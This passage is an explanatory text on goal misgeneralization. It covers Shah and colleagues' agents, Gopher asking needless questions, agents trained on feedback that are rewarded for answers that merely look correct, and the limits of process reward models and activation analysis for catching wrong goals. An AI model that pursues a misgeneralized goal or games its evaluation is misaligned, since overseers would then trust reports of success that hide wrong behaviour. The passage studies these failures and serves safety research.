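| The network lost its ability | Blur makes a network that sorts by shape guess on 80% of photographs | 60% | The agent runs into obstacles |
| It follows the wrong rule, and the rules often conflict | 40% of products have swapped colors | 60% | The coin is elsewhere |
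| It follows the wrong rule, but the rules rarely conflict | 1% of products have swapped colors | 99% | The coin is nearly always at the end |

The first two networks have the same accuracy but need different repairs. Sharper photographs would fix the first but not the second, which needs training examples with swapped colors. Some improvements can even make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a biased estimate of reward. If it gets better at predicting the effects of its actions, it also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

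A capable agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

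In the third case, a report of 99% accuracy would be correct but would give no sign of a problem. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward, so it excludes this case. The network has still learned the wrong rule, and its accuracy will fall to 60% if swapped colors reach 40% of products.

Shah and colleagues showed a language model called Gopher ten dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before working out an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and then correctly answered 8. Its behavior fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. An evaluator who scored only the final answer would have marked it right.

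### Agents that use language models

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, raises the same concern about language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. It warns that training on feedback may reward agents for answers that look correct instead of for completing the task, and that a small difference between the intended and learned goals can affect many later actions.

One possible safeguard is a process reward model, which scores each step of an agent's reasoning. According to the survey, the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they can detect a wrong objective over a long task. Such detection might be hard. In CoinRun, for example, jumping over an obstacle is a good move whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level, so the step scores could be perfect until the agent runs past the coin.

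Another approach is to examine the model's internal activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that had to reach a goal square in a grid. Its activations encoded a rough map with its own position and the goal's, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. The researchers conclude that behavioral tests need to be combined with this kind of analysis. If an agent encodes the location of the coin differently from the end of the level, an observer might be able to tell from its activations which one it is heading for, even while the coin is still at the end of the level. But a goal in a grid has a location to look for, and it is much less clear what to look for when the goal is to satisfy a customer or write correct code.
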